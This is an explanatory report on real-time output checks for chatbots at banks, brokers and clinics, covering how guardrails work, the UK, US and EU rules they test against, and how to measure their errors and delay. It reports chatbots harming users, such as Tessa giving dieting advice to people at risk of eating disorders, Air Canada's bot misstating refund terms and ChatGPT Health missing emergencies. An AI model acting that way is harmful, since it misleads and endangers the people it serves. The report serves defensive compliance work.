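# Real-time output guardrails for customer-facing AI in finance, health and other regulated services

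## What an output guardrail is and why regulated firms use one

An output guardrail, or output check, is an automatic test that a firm applies to a language model's reply before the customer receives it. If the check flags the reply, the firm's software can withhold it, send a safer one or bring in a member of staff. Banks, insurers and clinics use these checks because they are responsible for what their assistants tell customers, and their rules cover much that the developers of general-purpose models did not consider. A firm's policy is its written statement of what a reply must, may and must not contain, and a reply that breaks the policy is a violation. Suppose a bank's assistant sends 100,000 replies a day, 500 of which are violations. The check's usefulness depends on how many of the 500 it stops and how it affects the other 99,500.

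### From question to reply

Suppose a customer of the invented bank asks whether she can take money out of a fixed-term savings account early. The bank's software sends the model her message along with standing instructions (what the assistant is for, which subjects to avoid), the earlier turns of the conversation, and usually a few passages that a search program has just retrieved from the bank's documents, ideally the terms of her account. If the answer depends on her own details, the model may first generate a tool call, a structured request that the software carries out, such as looking up a balance. The software then adds the result to the text the model receives.

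The model treats all of this as one string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, often with some randomness, adds it to the end of the string, and repeats the process, so a 200-token reply takes 200 rounds. No step in this loop checks the finished sentence against the terms of the account. If the search program retrieved the terms of a different account, the reply will read as fluently as a correct one.

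A firm can check the customer's message, the assistant's tool calls or the assistant's reply. Checking the message can stop abuse or an attempt to trick the assistant before the model generates anything. Checking a tool call can stop a payment to the wrong person before the software executes it.

Checks on the customer's message are limited because the customer's words are poor evidence of what the assistant will answer. They can also flag harmless messages. In January 2025 the financial technology commentator David Birch posted his exchange with a chatbot of the British bank Virgin Money. He had asked whether he could merge two of his savings accounts, which was possible, but the chatbot reprimanded him for his language and warned that the chat might end. The word "virgin" apparently triggered the response (Hogg, 2025, *Virgin Money chatbot tells off customer who typed word ‘virgin’*). The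 bank apologised and withdrew the chatbot, an older system that used basic language processing. It said that more than a single banned word was involved, so the exact mechanism is unknown.

That is a small embarrassment, and one of few documented cases from finance. The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, receives very few complaints about firms' use of AI, according to Regulation Tomorrow. There may be few errors to complain about, or customers may seldom find out that an answer was wrong or that software wrote it.

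For most violations, it is better to check the reply, because the customer reads and acts on it, and because the check works regardless of what went wrong earlier, such as a bad search result, a manipulated prompt or an unannounced upgrade by a supplier. However, a check on the reply cannot undo a payment that a tool call has already made.

### Why instructions and safety training leave a gap

The cheaper remedy is to tell the model what to avoid in its standing instructions. The developer has usually also given the model safety training, which teaches it by example to refuse dangerous requests. Both make a forbidden sentence less likely, but neither rules it out, because an instruction is only more text in the model's input and training only adjusts the numbers from which the model computes its probabilities. If the two together keep 99.5% of the invented bank's replies within policy, the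 remaining 0.5% are its 500 violations a day.

Safety training also mainly targets content that would be harmful from anybody, such as directions for building a weapon. But a bank that lacks permission to give advice may break the law by suggesting that a customer move her savings into a share fund, even though the same suggestion from a friend would be harmless. A safe question can still get an unlawful reply. In *FinGuard*, Dou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found this combination in 2.9% of their expert-labelled test pairs.

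### Five kinds of bad reply

Bad replies differ in what a check needs in front of it to recognise them. The examples here all belong to the invented bank.

| Kind | Invented example | What the check needs |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden advice | "With your savings, I would put everything into our share fund." | The reply and the policy |
| False statement | "You can withdraw early at no charge", when the terms set a charge | The terms of that account |
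| Missing disclosure | A loan quote with a monthly payment and no annual rate | A list of the wording each subject requires |
| Leaked personal data | Another customer's address | The identity of the person asking, and which data are theirs |
| Mishandled emergency | A customer writes that a caller wants him to move his money to a "safe account"; the reply explains how to raise his transfer limit | The customer's message as well as the reply |

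A single reply can belong to several of these kinds. Forbidden advice is the only kind that can break the rules even when it is true. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* describes a July 2026 lawsuit that accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence. This remains an allegation and concerns a general chatbot, but a clinic's own assistant could face the same objection for giving advice that any doctor would agree with.

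False statements are probably the most familiar kind. *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) reported that major AI models failed to answer financial questions correctly in 57% of cases. Those were general models without access to a bank's documents, so the figure is weak evidence of how a well-supplied assistant would perform. Older, rule-based chatbots also make mistakes. Federal auditors found in October 2025 that Charlie, the rule-based chatbot run by Canada's tax agency, gave correct information about a third of the time, according to CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025). The agency's staff did worse, answering general questions about individual tax accurately 17% of the time in test calls for the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres*. A firm that proposes to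 replace a faulty assistant with people should therefore measure their accuracy too.

The best recent evidence on emergencies comes from a test of a consumer product, OpenAI's health assistant ChatGPT Health. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai gave it 60 patient scenarios that clinicians had written across 21 specialties. They varied details such as the patient's gender and the presence of lab results, and compared nearly 1,000 responses with doctors' judgments. MedBound Times' *ChatGPT Health Missed Over Half of Medical Emergencies in AI Triage Test* summarises the study, which appeared in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. ChatGPT Health handled textbook emergencies such as strokes reasonably well. But it advised staying at home or booking a routine appointment in 51.6% of all the cases that needed immediate hospital care, according to Health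 Tech World's *ChatGPT Health ‘could feasibly lead to unnecessary harm and death’, expert warns*. In one asthma scenario, it listed early signs of respiratory failure and still recommended waiting.

Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* reports that the same system also raised false alarms, sending 64.8% of safe people to immediate care. Its referrals to a suicide crisis line sometimes appeared in low-risk conversations and failed to appear when a user described a specific plan. A check that only forced more warnings into replies would have fixed the missed emergencies but made the false alarms worse.

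### Moffatt v. Air Canada

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerns a false statement by the airline's chatbot. On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could still claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to the airline's bereavement policy, which did not allow passengers to claim the rate after completing their trip.

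Moffatt bought two full-price flights and applied for the refund on 17 November. In February 2023 an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused to pay. It argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of a site against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

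The trade press has made much of the Air Canada ruling, which decided one small claim based on whether the airline had taken reasonable care. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* credits it with establishing that companies are liable for what their AI systems state on their behalf, which is a broad principle to draw from such a case. It is also uncertain whether a language model was involved, since Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used.

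This hardly matters for the choice of check. The reply was polite, on topic and free of any word that a firm would think to ban, so a word list would have passed it. A groundedness test, which checks whether the documents supplied to the assistant support the statements in its reply, could have caught it. The document that contradicted this reply was one click away. A hand-written rule that replaced every answer about bereavement refunds with approved text would also have worked, if someone at the airline had foreseen the problem.

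### Tessa

From February 2022, the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) offered Tessa, a chatbot for people at risk of an eating disorder, on its website. Tessa's designers deliberately avoided generated text. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes how Tessa worked through prewritten conversations, using an algorithm to sort users' answers into positive, negative and unsure so that it could give a suitable scripted response. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* objects that this algorithm means Tessa was never truly rule-based. That may be right, but a chatbot that chooses among approved sentences is much less risky than one that composes its own.

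It still carried risk. When the chatbot asked users to list things they liked about themselves, one said that they hated their appearance and had no friends or achievements. The chatbot replied, "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!" A test of that sentence alone would find nothing wrong, so a check has to cover both the reply and the message it answers. Chan and colleagues found such failures by hand. Each month, seven of them divided up the transcripts, reviewed 4,000 to 5,000 lines each in two hours or less, and rewrote what had gone wrong. At that pace, reviewing the invented bank's replies would take about 40 to 50 hours of work every day, or more if they were longer than text messages, and customers would already have received them.

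The larger failure came in late May 2023. Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had had an eating disorder herself, asked Tessa a harmless question about how it supported people with eating disorders. Tessa soon told her that she could lose one to two pounds a week by eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned, according to her account in Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023). NEDA took the chatbot down within 24 hours of receiving her screenshots.

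NEDA and Cass, the company that operated its chatbot, disagree about how the advice got there. In a statement that appears in Cheddar's *How chatbots are replacing humans on eating disorder help line*, NEDA at first blamed hackers and insisted that its arrangement with Cass did not allow generated text. Michiel Rauws, the head of Cass, told Michigan Public that a systems upgrade the year before had added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI, and that NEDA's contract covered it. NEDA's chief executive replied that nobody had told the association and that it would not have agreed. If NEDA is right, it did not know that the chatbot bearing its name could compose new sentences. But Rauws said that NEDA had itself reported an earlier answer from the same feature that fell outside its guidelines, which would suggest that it did know. In either case, a check on the chatbot's reply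 would have been useful.

Tessa needed nearly the opposite check from Air Canada's chatbot. Maxwell herself said the advice might sound benign to a general listener, and a comparison with ordinary dieting guidance might well have cleared it, but it violated NEDA's policy for these particular users. A crude rule-based filter, with written instructions to flag calorie targets and pounds per week, could have stopped the reply. It would have helped less with an earlier complaint. In October 2022 NEDA had passed on screenshots of Tessa urging a user to choose "healthy" snacks over "unhealthy" ones. A ban on those words would also have blocked the program's own lessons on healthy eating. Telling the snack advice apart from the lessons requires a model-based filter, which uses a trained model to assess the whole passage.

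### Counting a check's errors

To say that a check could have caught a reply is to say nothing about how often it would, or how many good replies it would stop along the way. Suppose the invented bank installs a check that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of acceptable replies. One day's traffic then divides like this:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 450 | 50 | 500 |
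| Acceptable replies | 1,990 | 97,510 | 99,500 |
| All replies | 2,440 | 97,560 | 100,000 |

Recall is the share of violations that the check catches, here 450 of 500, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable replies that it wrongly flags, here 1,990 of 99,500, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged replies that are violations, here 450 of 2,440, or about 18%. So more than four in five flags are false alarms, despite the high recall and low false-positive rate.

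The cause is the base rate, the share of all replies that are violations before any check, which at this bank is 0.5%. Acceptable replies outnumber violations by 199 to 1, so even a small percentage of them outnumbers a large percentage of the violations. The check still reduces violations among the replies that reach customers from one in 200 to about one in 1,950, but it also delays or replaces good answers to 1,990 customers a day.

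Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, would not show this. The check scores 97.96%, while a check that never flagged anything would score 99.5%.

Researchers often report F1 instead, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is twice their product divided by their sum. With precision at 0.184 and recall at 0.9, F1 is about 0.31. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a check can't get a high F1 by flagging everything. But F1, like precision, depends on the base rate. On a test set of 500 violations and 500 acceptable replies, the same check still catches 450 violations but wrongly flags only 10 acceptable replies. Precision rises to 98% and F1 to 0.94, although the check would still raise 1,990 false alarms on its first day at the bank.

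## What the rules require of a reply and how to turn them into tests

The counts above depend on somebody being able to tell which replies are violations. For a regulated firm, that starts with the law, which is rarely written in a form that software can apply. For example, a British bank's communications must be "clear, fair and not misleading", including all 100,000 replies that the invented bank's assistant sends in a day. No program can look up whether a sentence is fair, so somebody at the bank has to break the duty into smaller statements, each true or false of a given reply, and work out what information a check needs to test each one.

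How much work it takes to turn a rule into a test depends on who wrote the rule. Financial regulators in Britain and the US have mostly applied their existing, general rules to AI. US states have passed narrow health laws about what a chatbot must display or must not call itself, and some of these can be turned into tests almost as written.

### The UK's Consumer Duty

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how British financial firms treat their customers. Its Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The FCA's chapter on consumer understanding, *PRIN 2A.5 Consumer Duty*, matters most for a chatbot. The FCA last updated it on 26 June 2026. It applies to every communication from a firm to a retail customer, in any channel, even when the communication concerns no particular product.

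A firm's communications must be clear, fair and not misleading. They must also meet customers' information needs, be likely to be understood, and equip customers to make timely and informed decisions. The firm must tailor them to the complexity of the product, any signs that customers are vulnerable, and its own role, including whether it is giving regulated advice or only information. A further rule on one-to-one conversations refers to "interactive dialogue", which fits a chat window well. It requires the firm, where appropriate, to adapt what it says to the individual customer and ask whether she understands, especially when the information prompts her to make a decision.

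The accompanying guidance recommends plain language and prominent key facts. It also advises firms to avoid unnecessary disclaimers and not to give customers so much information that they can't decide well. A check that only looked for missing caveats would push the assistant towards the long, hedged replies that the guidance discourages, so the bank also needs to test for unnecessary disclaimers and excess information.

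The same chapter requires firms, where appropriate, to test communications before sending them and to monitor their effects afterwards. A bank can show a letter to a panel of customers first, but an AI assistant's reply is generated just before the customer reads it, so the bank can only test the assistant on sample questions and monitor the effects of its replies. An output check helps but doesn't replace that work, because the rule is meant to find out whether communications support good outcomes, and a reply can pass every check and still confuse people. WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026) takes the Duty to mean that firms should test AI outputs for fairness, suitability and foreseeable harm, and document the tests.

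Many firms fall short even with ordinary letters and web pages. The FCA's March 2026 review of firms' practice, *Consumer understanding*, found weaknesses including poor evidence of testing, weak monitoring and unclear responsibility for decisions, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA findings on approach to consumer understanding outcome* (2026).

Vulnerability is the hardest part of the Duty to test because its signs are usually in the customer's message or file. Alexis Stevens, of the British charity Money and Mental Health, describes a trial in which a mystery shopper told a bank's chatbot about a mental health problem that was affecting their spending. The chatbot recognised the disclosure and passed the shopper to a member of staff within about a minute. This single conversation, at a bank that had worked with the charity for years, doesn't show how often chatbots manage this. It is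 still a good passing example for a test that checks whether the reply offers contact with a member of staff when a customer discloses a mental health problem that affects their money.

### Guidance, targeted support and advice

The invented bank has no permission to give investment advice, so its policy has to define advice. The FCA's *The Mills Review*, a July 2026 study of AI in retail finance, describes regulated advice as personal recommendations based on individual circumstances, and guidance as information that may narrow a customer's options without making a personal recommendation. Under the underlying legislation, which is more exact, a firm makes a personal recommendation when it recommends a step, such as buying, selling or holding, that concerns a particular investment, and either presents the step as suitable for the customer or bases it on the customer's circumstances.

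Each element excludes some replies that look like advice. "Shares have often beaten cash over long periods" names no particular investment. "Our one-year savings account would suit you" is personal and particular, but an ordinary savings account doesn't count as an investment here. A check that flagged the word "suit" would block it anyway. The reply may still breach the Consumer Duty, for example by steering a customer who needs her money next month into an account that locks it up.

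Two recent changes have complicated the line. Since 6 April 2026, firms have been able to offer ready-made suggestions to groups of consumers with common characteristics under the targeted support regime, as Freeths' *Targeted support and the advice gap* explains. This is a separate regulated activity that needs its own permission. The FCA's *Advice Guidance Boundary Review (Targeted Support) Instrument 2026* (2026) also amends the regulator's guidance on which activities need authorisation, so a policy written in 2025 may quote superseded wording. For a firm with permission, a sensible test is whether the reply reproduces an approved suggestion and whether the customer belongs to the group the firm designed it for. A suggestion the model composed for one customer alone would fail.

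On 2 December 2026, the FCA published final rules on limited-scope advice in *PS26/27* (2026). The rules let firms make recommendations on specific needs without assessing a client's entire finances, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA launches limited scope advice framework* (2026). They take effect on 2 June 2027, according to Wraight's *FCA finalises rules letting firms give narrower advice on single money decisions* (2026). Limited-scope advice is still advice, so the change doesn't help the invented bank. A bank with permission to advise would have to keep its present test until June and then switch to a new one, which is a good reason to store a start and end date with every test.

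The boundary of regulated advice may move again. The Mills Review recommends monitoring it and perhaps adjusting targeted support later, if AI makes fewer errors. Only about 9% of consumers receive traditional regulated advice, according to the review, and regulated firms complain that they can't offer the personalised help that general-purpose AI products already give. The review finds that the boundary is clear for separate conversations between people but harder to apply when software gives continuous, personalised answers. Professional Adviser's *FCA* (2026) reported that in October an FCA board member also called the boundary blurred.

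For example, suppose a customer of the invented bank mentions her age, her savings and her wish to retire early in three separate messages. The assistant then replies that the share fund "has done well for people with long horizons". That sentence could appear in a brochure, but after those three messages a compliance specialist might reasonably call it a recommendation based on her circumstances.

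### What the FCA expects of AI systems

The FCA has long said that it will not write AI-specific rules. Firms welcomed this, but found it hard to see how the existing rules applied to new uses. On 19 October 2026 the regulator responded with *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practice from its supervision and its testing programmes. An analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, in LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), identifies three areas of focus: the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. The lawyers expect closer scrutiny and advise firms to compare each use of AI with the examples and be ready to show how they meet the regulator's expectations. The examples can help someone writing a check to interpret the Consumer Duty, but they don't add a new duty.

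The FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) on 24 November. It addresses firms, technology providers and social media platforms that offer AI agents, which can take actions such as moving money. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for a system whether they built it or bought it. Firms should understand how much autonomy a system has and what controls it needs in real time. A British bank in the position of NEDA, the eating disorders association, would therefore have to answer for its chatbot's replies even if a supplier had changed the system without telling it.

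The regulator also wants AI providers to warn users how far they can rely on what a model tells them about money, using disclaimers that are consistent and "proportionate", as Albu reports. O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA emphasises 'consumer transparency' in AI expectations*, also identifies transparent communication as the main message for insurers. The call for disclaimers is in tension with the Consumer Duty's guidance against unnecessary ones. The word "proportionate" probably resolves this, since a reply about how pension withdrawals work may need a sentence on its limits, while a reply about branch opening hours does not. A test should therefore name the subjects that call for a disclaimer and treat a disclaimer on any other subject as unnecessary.

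British law is vaguer about records. The FCA's general rule requires a firm to keep records good enough for the regulator to monitor its compliance, but it does not list what to keep from a chat. Regulation Tomorrow reports that the Financial Ombudsman Service has asked the FCA for clear expectations on record-keeping, routes to a human and disputes in which no human took part. The Ombudsman also wants firms to explain how AI contributed to an outcome, as A&O Shearman's *UK FOS response to FCA on the long-term impact of AI* also notes. The Mills Review warns that a firm may need to show why it treated one customer differently from another. The transcript alone would seldom be enough, because it doesn't contain the documents the model received.

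### US finance

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), regulates US brokers. Its Rule 2210 requires communications with the public to be fair and balanced. It prohibits false, exaggerated, promissory or misleading claims, and the omission of a material fact if this would make the communication misleading. FINRA reminded its members in 2024 that its rules are technology-neutral and cover generative AI, including tools from outside suppliers.

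The supervision a written message needs depends partly on how many people receive it. If a firm sends it to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days, it is a retail communication, and a qualified principal (a senior, registered supervisor) must generally approve it before use. If it goes to 25 or fewer, it is correspondence, which the firm must supervise and review but need not approve in advance. FINRA has confirmed that a chatbot's messages can fall into either class. A reply composed for one customer looks like correspondence. But if the assistant gives hundreds of customers nearly the same paragraph about a fund, the firm has in effect published it, and it is safer to have a principal approve the paragraph and to test that replies match it.

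The SEC's Regulation Best Interest adds duties whenever a broker recommends a securities transaction or an investment strategy to a retail customer. Whether a message is a recommendation depends on factors such as whether the customer could reasonably take it as a call to action and how closely the firm has tailored it to her. The SEC has declined to reduce these factors to a formula. As under the British rules on advice, the earlier turns of the chat are part of the evidence.

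The US rules on records are much more specific than the British ones. SEC Rule 17a-4 requires brokers to keep copies of communications about their business for at least three years, the first two in an easily accessible place. They must store electronic records either in a form that nobody can rewrite or with an audit trail that allows the original to be recreated. Investment advisers generally keep theirs for five years. A draft that a check withheld never reached the customer, so it isn't clearly a communication the firm sent. A firm would be wise to keep it anyway, as evidence that its supervision works.

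Federal consumer-protection law also prohibits banks and lenders from deceptive practices, which are those likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to her decision, even if the firm did not intend to mislead. In June 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned that a bank could break the law if its chatbot gave wrong information or failed to recognise that a customer was invoking her legal rights. For example, if a customer writes that she never made a 60-dollar payment, her message can count as a notice of error under the federal rules on electronic transfers, which obliges the bank to investigate within a set time. A chatbot that replied with a true and polite explanation of how card payments work would have missed the notice. The bureau has cut back its work sharply since 2025, but the statute remains and state attorneys general can enforce it.

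### Health: privacy and the medical-device boundary

The main US health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), covers most clinics and health insurers, and suppliers that handle patient data for them. A clinic may give a patient her own information, but it must verify who is asking if it does not already know. Whether a reply complies therefore depends on who receives it. For example, a clinic may tell a patient "Your blood test was normal", but the same reply is a breach if her brother is using her phone number to ask.

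HIPAA also applies when the clinic sends replies to an outside company's guard model, a classifier trained to tell acceptable text from unacceptable text. That company receives patient data, so the clinic needs a contract with it that meets HIPAA's terms. European and British data protection law gives health data extra protection too.

US law also treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Congress excluded administrative software (such as appointment booking), general wellness products with no connection to disease, and some tools that support health professionals who can independently review the basis of a recommendation. The last exclusion does not cover software that makes recommendations to patients. Booking a visit therefore does not make a clinic's assistant a medical device, but telling patients what their symptoms probably mean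 could make it one.

Regulators infer what a product is for mainly from its design and its maker's claims, so no test of a single reply can establish whether the assistant is a medical device. A test can check whether a reply stays within the purpose the clinic has declared. If the clinic describes the assistant as an administrative helper, any reply that names a likely diagnosis violates the clinic's policy, even if the diagnosis is correct.

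### State health laws and the EU's AI Act

Since January 2025, California has required that AI-generated messages from clinics and doctors' offices about a patient's clinical information include a disclaimer that AI generated them and instructions for reaching a human. The disclaimer must appear at the start of a letter or email and stay on display throughout a chat. Messages about appointments and bills are exempt, as are messages that a licensed professional has read and reviewed. A check therefore needs data on the subject of the reply, what the screen displays and whether a licensed professional has read and reviewed the text.

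Another California law, in force since January 2026, prohibits AI products from using words, letters or phrases that imply that a licensed person is providing the care or advice. A word list will catch obvious cases, such as "Dr" before a chatbot's name, but not phrases like "in my twenty years on the ward".

Utah requires a business to tell customers they are dealing with generative AI if they clearly ask. People in licensed professions must disclose it without being asked in high-risk exchanges, such as those that involve health data and personal advice. A test for the first rule has to check the customer's question as well as the reply, because "I'm happy to help with that" is acceptable after most questions but not after "Am I talking to a real person?"

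Illinois goes further and, since August 2025, has barred AI from communicating therapeutically with clients and from making therapeutic decisions on its own. A licensed professional must review and approve any treatment plan that AI drafts. The state can fine offenders up to $10,000 per violation. Nevada prohibits companies from offering AI systems that provide what would count as professional mental health care. Neither law stops an assistant from booking a session with a therapist, but a clinic has to set its own policy for replies that fall between booking and therapy. If a patient writes that she hasn't stopped crying since her diagnosis, "I'm sorry, would you like me to find you an appointment today?" is clearly administrative. "Try writing down the thought that upsets you most, and then the evidence against it" is a technique from cognitive behavioural therapy, and an Illinois clinic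 should treat it as a violation.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design systems that interact with people so that those people are told they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. The notice must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to postpone other parts of the Act, chiefly the rules for high-risk systems, did not change that date. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover. The simplest way to comply is a permanent notice in the chat window. The output check then only needs to catch replies that contradict the notice, such as "Yes, I'm a member of the team here in Lyon".

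### From a duty to a test

Suppose the invented bank's compliance team starts with the words "not misleading" and a subject that customers often raise, early withdrawals. It could ask a model or a reviewer, "Is this reply misleading about early withdrawals?" Each would then have to invent a definition of misleading. Narrower statements leave less room for this:

- Any charge that the reply states is the charge in the terms of this customer's account.
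- If the reply tells the customer that she can withdraw early, it also states the charge.
- The reply promises the money no sooner than the terms allow.

Each statement makes one claim, so a failure shows what went wrong. Most statements apply only to some replies, so they need a separate result, "does not apply". Suppose 95 of 100 replies mention no charge and three of the other five misstate the charge. Counting "does not apply" as a pass would give a pass rate of 97%, although the assistant was wrong in 60% of the replies that mentioned a charge.

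Splitting a duty can also miss problems, because a reply can satisfy all three statements and still mislead, for instance by mentioning the charge only after four paragraphs about interest. The team should therefore keep the broad question too and have people apply it to a sample of replies.

The next step is to name the evidence needed to check each statement. Some statements can be checked from the reply alone, while others require the conversation, the customer's file or a source document such as the account terms. That evidence has to be available in the second or so before the customer sees the answer. If the account terms sit in a system that the check can't query, the first statement above can't be tested in real time, however clear its wording. The bank could then connect the system, keep the assistant off the subject, or accept that people will find such errors afterwards.

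The team then writes examples of replies that pass and fail. The most useful ones come in pairs that differ in a single detail, because they show what makes a reply fail. For example, "Our share fund holds about 400 companies and can lose value" passes the test for advice, but "Our share fund holds about 400 companies, which is what you need at your age" fails it. Easy examples make a test look reliable but are weak evidence that it is. Once the assistant is in use, the team should add real replies, since customers phrase things in ways that a compliance team would never think of.

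Two experts now label a fresh set of replies independently. They should have exactly the evidence that the check will have. If an expert looks up the account terms while the check has only the reply, the check will look worse than it is. The experts also need a "cannot tell" option. If they use it often for one statement, the team has probably specified too little evidence to judge it.

When the labels differ, the experts compare reasons before voting. Sometimes one of them has misread the reply, but often both have read it correctly and the policy doesn't settle the case. For example, it may be unclear whether "has done well for people with long horizons" counts as a recommendation. Somebody with authority over the policy should decide, add the decision to the policy with the reply as an example, and have the experts recheck earlier labels that the decision affects. The team should also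 keep the original labels, because they show how clear the policy was before the discussion.

### Six duties worked through

All the replies and organizations here are invented. The first two replies come from the bank, the third from a US broker and the rest from a clinic in California.

| Duty | Statement to test | Evidence | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Consumer Duty: not misleading | Any early-withdrawal charge in the reply matches this customer's terms | Reply, account terms | "Closing early costs 90 days' interest", when the terms set 90 days | The same sentence, when the terms set 180 |
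| UK advice boundary: no personal recommendation without permission | The reply neither presents a particular investment as suitable for the customer nor recommends one because of her circumstances | Reply, conversation | "The share fund can fall as well as rise. An adviser can tell you whether it suits you." | "You won't need the money for 20 years, so choose the share fund." |
| FINRA Rule 2210: no promissory claims | The reply does not promise that a share fund will gain value | Reply alone | "The fund has risen in some years and fallen in others." | "This fund will double your money." |
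| HIPAA: disclosure only to those entitled | Any patient information in the reply belongs to the verified user, or to someone for whom that user may act | Reply, verified identity, patient file | "Your blood test was normal", to the patient | The same sentence, to her brother |
| California: label for AI-generated clinical messages | If the reply contains clinical information and no licensed professional has reviewed it, the chat displays the disclaimer and a route to a human | Reply, screen display, review record | A test result under a permanent AI notice with the clinic's phone number | The same result with no notice |
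| California: no posing as a clinician | The reply does not imply that a licensed person is giving the advice | Reply, assistant's displayed name | "I'm the clinic's automated assistant." | "Speaking as your nurse, I wouldn't worry." |

The blood-test sentence is the clearest example of a duty that can't be checked from the reply alone. A model given only those five words could only guess, however many examples it was trained on. A few lines of ordinary software can compare the identity on the patient's record with that of the verified user. For the advice boundary, all the evidence is in the conversation, but weighing it takes judgment, so experts are most likely to disagree about it.

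### Why expert disagreement limits measured accuracy

A firm measures a check by comparing its verdicts with experts' labels, so errors in the labels show up as errors in the check. If 5% of the labels are wrong, at random, a perfect check would score 95%. More generally, a check with true accuracy *a*, measured with labels that are wrong at a rate *e*, will score *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e* on average if the two kinds of error are independent. The second term counts the cases where a wrong verdict agrees with a wrong label. With *a* at 98% and *e* at 5%, the score is 93.2%.

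Nobody knows *e* directly, but disagreement between experts gives an idea of it. Suppose two experts label 200 replies about share funds, chosen to include many hard cases. Both call 40 of them violations and 140 acceptable, and each flags another 10 that the other passes. They agree on 180 of 200, or 90%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, since each calls three quarters of the replies acceptable. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

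κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is 0.25² + 0.75², or 0.625, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625), or about 0.73, which researchers usually call substantial agreement. But if the bank treated one expert's labels as the truth, the other expert would have a recall of only 80%, catching 40 of 50 violations. A check that scored 90% against the same labels would not necessarily be better than the second expert, because it might only have learned the first expert's habits.

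The problem is worse when violations are rare. Suppose a random sample of 10,000 of the invented bank's replies contains 50 violations. The labeller finds all 50 but also marks 1% of the 9,950 acceptable replies as violations, which adds about 100 and brings the labelled total to about 150. A perfect check would flag only the 50 real violations, so its measured recall would be about 33%.

Fixing this takes little work, because the mistakes are concentrated in the 100 or so replies where the check and the label differ. A second expert would remove most of the error by reviewing those replies without knowing which verdict came from the check. The expert should also read a random sample of the other 9,900, to look for cases where the check and the label are both wrong. Two competent people will still disagree about some replies, even with the policy and all the evidence in front of them. The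 bank should report the check's results on these separately, since calling either verdict an error would be arbitrary.

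## How much delay a check may add

A check on a reply about early withdrawals has to process the reply, the conversation and the account terms while the customer waits. How long customers will wait depends a good deal on whether they are typing or talking. Checks can usually take a second or two in a chat window, but a few tenths of a second at most on a phone call, and many voice assistants are slow even before any check begins.

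Latency is the delay between a request and its result. An average does not show the worst cases, so engineers also measure tail latency, the delay of the slowest few per cent of requests.

### How long people will wait

People leave very short gaps between turns in conversation. Across ten languages, the average gap between a yes-or-no question and its answer was 208 milliseconds (ms), ranging from 7 ms in Japanese to 469 ms in Danish, according to *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*. Finding and preparing a word takes at least 600 ms, according to *Gesture, spatial cognition and the evolution of language*, so people must start planning their answer while the other person is still talking. Most voice assistants wait for the caller to finish, and an output check can't start until there is a reply to test.

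Callers will tolerate a delay of more than 208 ms from a machine. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents*, Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues (2025) had people talk to animated characters in virtual reality that answered after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds. Longer delays worsened the experience, especially beyond 4 seconds. Characters that filled the gap with a thinking gesture and a phrase such as "Hmm, let's see..." seemed quicker to respond, but a loading icon with a sound made no significant difference. Participants could see that the character was still there, whereas a caller who hears nothing for 4 seconds may think the line has dropped, so the limit for a phone call is probably lower.

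The evidence on text is mixed. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 240 people writing or advice tasks and an assistant whose first words appeared after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. The delay did not change how people used the assistant. Those who waited 2 seconds rated its answers as less thoughtful (5.76 out of 7) than those who waited 9 seconds (6.09) or 20 seconds (6.11). Some took the delay as a sign that the AI was thinking. But the participants were being paid to finish the tasks, and a customer checking whether her salary has arrived is unlikely to think better of an answer because it took longer.

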